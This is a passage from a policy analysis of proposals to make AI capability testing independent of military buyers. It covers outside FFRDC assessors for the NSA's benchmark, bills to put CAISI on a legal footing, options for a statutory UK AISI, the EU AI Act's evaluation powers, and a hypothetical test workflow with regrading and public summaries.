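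The rule on full production covers major programmes, and the Pentagon's 2025 awards to AI companies, worth up to $200 million each, are probably too small to qualify automatically. The director can designate a smaller programme as major, but the office has 45 civilian posts and little reason to take on more work.

The director can see any record in the Defense Department, but private developers hold most of the training data and internal test results for their models. The office also checks only what a buyer needs to know. Even if the director found a model unfit for combat and the Pentagon refused to buy it, its developer could still release it to the public.

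Private ownership alone does not rule out strong oversight. Utilities own most American nuclear reactors, and the NRC can inspect them because nobody may run a reactor without its licence. AI developers need no such licence. A reactor also stays in one place, so its operator can shut it down when an inspector finds a fault, but nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public.

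## Proposals to separate AI testing from military purchasing

Few people who want to reform AI testing aim to separate it from military purchasing. Most want bigger budgets, legal rights of access or a second opinion on the NSA's benchmark, and more distance from the armed forces would be a side effect. How much distance each plan would create depends on who appoints and pays the testers, whether they can see secret material, whether they must report, and how a military customer could still affect the result.

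### Outside assessors for the NSA's benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists published the most direct proposal, by Mingyan Liu, in October 2026. Liu wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as outside assessors, because the NSA both sets and applies its own standard. An FFRDC is a non-profit laboratory that works for a government sponsor and may not compete for ordinary business. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies authorise them.

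Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have experience with AI and cyber security and already have the secure buildings and technical staff the work requires.

According to Liu, these centres have no stake in whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers for money. This is an advantage over auditors hired by the developer, but it rules out only conflicts of interest involving the developer. The Defense Department sponsors all four centres, and within it the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre. The Pentagon's research office, headed by Emil Michael, has long sponsored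 Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. Michael wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic while negotiating the company's contract.

A centre that criticised the NSA's threshold would therefore be criticising its own sponsor or a close colleague of its sponsor. The Pentagon can also interrupt a centre's work, as it did by stopping the Institute for Defense Analyses' data contract in 2025. But FFRDC agreements typically run for several years, and a sponsor cannot easily find the same skills elsewhere. The centres would probably be good at catching technical mistakes, such as a benchmark that leaves out industrial control systems, because the NSA has little reason to defend such mistakes. They would be less dependable on how low to set the threshold, because a lower threshold brings the NSA more models.

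The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) sponsored by the Commerce Department. The Pentagon would then not control the centre's budget. There is a precedent, since NIST already sponsors a cyber security FFRDC that MITRE runs. But the laboratory would also help with export promotion and trade negotiations, so its sponsor would have a commercial reason to want good results for American models.

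### A legal basis for CAISI

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for strengthening CAISI, the civilian tester. CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the government or the companies is legally obliged to listen to them. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June suspension, apparently with little effect on the decision. It had about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, while UK AISI had almost six times as much. Distance from the Pentagon is of little use to a tester that can't afford to test well. Developers' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

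The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) dates that vote to 25 June, a week after the bill's introduction, and lists no later action.

The 16 June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have the commerce secretary appoint CAISI's director and sets no term of office. CAISI could run classified tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, whereas Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 2025 statement limited it to leading unclassified tests. It would have to consult the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies, and the commerce secretary would have to cover those consultations in a yearly report to two congressional committees.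 The director would have to publish a definition of the models covered, but would be allowed, not required, to publish test results. Releasing information that a developer supplied would require the developer's consent. These provisions would expire after five years.

The bill would have changed little of what happened to CAISI in 2026. Commerce could still have dropped Collin Burns as director within days. When White House officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, a director could have cited the bill's permission to publish, but the secretary could have replaced that director. The bill mainly protects the centre from abolition. It would do more for the centre's independence if it gave the director a fixed term, required Congress to be told the reasons for any removal, and required the centre to publish unclassified results instead of only allowing it to.

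The main disagreement has been over funding. The bill authorises $20 million a year, a ceiling that comes from the House Appropriations Committee. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that members put off changes to that amount. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, called for more than even the proposed amendments would have provided. A larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported.

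That draft would not give the director more job security. It borrows from the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill from February. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary would again appoint the director. The draft lost most Democrats' support over a clause overriding state AI laws, and its sponsors turned to trying to pass it in parts.

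One proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Commerce Department would license the private auditors, who would have no obvious tie to the armed forces. But the bill would exempt their reports to the government from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

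Congress could enact any of these proposals through the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither version is known to contain a clause on CAISI's mandate or independence. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, urges Congress to fund independent evaluation through defence and intelligence legislation. Nguyen describes the June memorandum as bringing testing in-house and making it a term of the supplier's contract, which is nearly the opposite of separating testing from purchasing.

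A Senate bill by Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would also strengthen the Pentagon as a buyer, by requiring more information from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that these companies would have to disclose who can reach their models' weights, report security incidents such as theft within 72 hours, and report worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding it significant. CAISI and the public would learn nothing from the reports unless the Pentagon shared them.

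According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Their reason is that Commerce exists to promote business, which can conflict with safety. But two of those moves would put CAISI under the same secretary as a military customer, either the NSA at Defense or NNSA at Energy. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed an independent agency outside Commerce with power to enforce safety standards. That would avoid both conflicts, but it is much more than the House committee has been willing to consider.

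### Proposals for a statutory British institute

UK AISI is better funded than CAISI but has no statutory basis. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a new oversight body with power over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

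Reformers disagree about whether the institute should also regulate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body without regulatory power, at arm's length from ministers. A 2025 ControlAI briefing called for a regulator under the science department, which the government has since abolished, and said that ministers had already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. The Blair plan would better keep ministers out of individual tests, but ControlAI's would make it easier for the institute to obtain a model that a developer preferred to withhold. Parliament could combine them by giving an arm's-length tester a right of access to models and leaving release decisions to someone else. It could also require the institute to publish the terms on which Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, helps with tests.

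The British government has begun by seeking new powers over AI companies. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised on 12 October to legislate "wherever necessary". A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. The amendment could apply to a foreign developer if, for example, a British energy company relied on that developer's model.

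These powers would make the institute less dependent on developers' goodwill, but Smith describes them as powers for the government, so ministers could still decide which tests to run. Detailed rules would come later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government also wants to limit international information sharing to European partners and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that includes the United States. Findings could still reach American agencies that use the same models.

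### A tester without an army

The European Commission has the legal power to demand access to general-purpose AI models, including their source code, and evaluate them. CAISI and UK AISI lack this power. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

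The European Commission has no army or intelligence agency, so it has no military or intelligence operations that restricting a model could disrupt. It does fund military research through the European Defence Fund, and EU member states' armies buy AI. But those armies would have to press the Commission through their governments, which often disagree with one another.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A model sold to the public is still covered even if an army also buys it. A special version like Claude Gov would probably be exempt, so the Commission could test the public model's safeguards but not the version with most of them removed.

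The largest gap is in testing AI models for nuclear weapons risks. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and the European Commission has no right to see French weapon designs or American Restricted Data. It would have to borrow French weapons scientists, who work for a military customer, or accept the errors of graders without security clearances. The AI Act also has no general requirement to publish evaluation results, and it protects developers' trade secrets.

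Critics say rules like these delay access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Britain had no comparable law, so the AI Act probably explains only part of the EU figure.

| Design | Who chooses the testers | Who pays | Access to secrets | How a military customer could still influence a test |
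| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFRDC under the Defense Department | The department designates the centre | Defense Department | Good | Through the centre's next contract |
| FFRDC under Commerce | Commerce selects the operator | Commerce Department | Needs other agencies' help | By supplying questions and experts |
| CAISI under the House bill | The commerce secretary appoints the director | Congress, through Commerce | Classified tests allowed | Through required consultation and borrowed staff |
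| UK AISI at arm's length | Probably a board that ministers appoint | UK government | Through Dstl and GCHQ | Through borrowed experts |
| European Commission | The Commission | EU budget | No nuclear-weapons secrets | Through member states |

### Rules for agencies that keep both roles

Even if Congress strengthened CAISI, the NSA and NNSA would keep testing and using models because they hold the relevant classified information. Internal rules could limit the harm from combining these roles by requiring separate chains of command for testers and buyers, a public register of tests, unclassified summaries by a fixed date, recusal of testers who come from purchasing agencies, and a protected way to take disagreements to Congress. These rules would cost much less than a new agency, but few people have proposed them for AI testing. The register, summary deadline and recusal rule apparently have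 no prominent advocate.

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is the obvious model for separate chains of command and unclassified reports. The closest current idea to a register of tests comes from Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which proposes keeping the benchmark secret but publishing the threshold of computing power or capability that triggers a review, so that developers know in advance whether to expect one. The same article mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders. Unlike either proposal, a register would record that a particular test took place.

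Public summaries would also help people who defend networks. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* points out that many security professionals at infrastructure companies will not see the NSA's results, and that developers without clearances may not see the results for their own models.

Recusal rules for AI testers are hard to design. American ethics law keeps officials out of matters in which they have a personal financial interest, but an NSA tester whose colleagues want a model usually has none. A useful rule would have to cover the agency's interest, for example by barring people from grading a model if they had worked on buying or operating it in the past year. In a letter the House of Commons published in September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal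 and require a change of role. The letter concerned the head of a public research agency who was taking a job with Anthropic, but the same question applies to the NSA's director, who cannot step aside from half of the agency's work.

NSA employees who dissent can already use a 1998 law to take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees through an inspector general. Specialists on loan from a civilian agency may not have the same protection, and the law is better suited to reporting abuses than to settling whether a threshold is too low. A rule could instead require any tester's written disagreement to be attached to the classified report to Congress.

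### Cost, delay, staff and leaks

Liu concedes that outside assessors would add time and expense, but replies that the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and staff. This addresses the expense better than the time. The $20 million a year in the House bill is 2.5% of the combined $800 million ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 awards to four AI companies, so the government can afford much better testing. A government review of up to 30 days leaves little time for another layer of assessment, though assessors could check the benchmark before any model arrives.

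Experts with security clearances are harder to find than funding. The four FFRDCs have some, but they already have other work, and Congress has usually limited how much work the Pentagon may order from its centres each year. The House bill would let Commerce hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service pay rules. That would help, but it would not be enough to test every frontier model in five domains. CAISI would still need to borrow people from agencies that use the models.

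Each additional laboratory with a copy of the model would also give spies another target. Assessors could avoid this by sharing one copy at a single secure site.

### One test from access to public summary

The strongest combination for the United States would have CAISI control the test, a Commerce-sponsored FFRDC check it, and the NSA provide expertise. This would require amending Executive Order 14409, which now gives the decision to the NSA Director. The following cyber test is hypothetical.

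Before the developer submits its model, the FFRDC reviews the benchmark and asks for more questions on power stations. CAISI records a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, the answers and the threshold of a 60% success rate. The public register then shows that CAISI has received the model and will test it for cyber capabilities.

Under one proposal, the model would go into an enclave that CAISI runs on day 1. NSA specialists could enter only if they have no part in buying models or attacking foreign networks. The Commerce Department's inspector general, who is outside the NSA's chain of command, would receive the access logs.

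By day 15 the testers have completed 400 runs. The NSA specialists mark 248 as successful attacks, a rate of 62%, which would make this a covered frontier model. The FFRDC's staff then regrade a random sample of 60 runs. If 20 of the original 400 grades are wrong, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The staff find three wrong grades, so they check the remaining runs and find that, in total, 20 of the 248 "successful" attacks never broke into anything. The corrected rate is 228 out of 400, or 57%, which puts the model below the threshold. An agency that wanted early access to more models might have overcounted successes in this way, intentionally or not.

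The NSA Director receives the draft report on day 20 and has five days to comment, but cannot change the text. CAISI's director decides on day 25. Congress's intelligence committees receive the classified report with the NSA's comments and any dissent from testers. CAISI sends every new software flaw to the board that decides whether to tell the manufacturer.

The unclassified summary is due on day 90. It lists the model and version, the dates, the subjects tested, the agencies that took part and the number of new flaws reported to manufacturers. It also discloses that a second grading changed 20 results and whether the NSA disagreed with the decision. It leaves out the questions, the score and the threshold, and the verdict appears only in a yearly total. To withhold the summary, officials must give Congress a written reason by the same date.

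The NSA could still affect this test through the questions it contributed, because grading the answers a second time would not reveal an attack that nobody thought to include. The agency could also exaggerate how much of the summary is secret. Unless Congress made the programme mandatory, the developer could refuse to submit the model.
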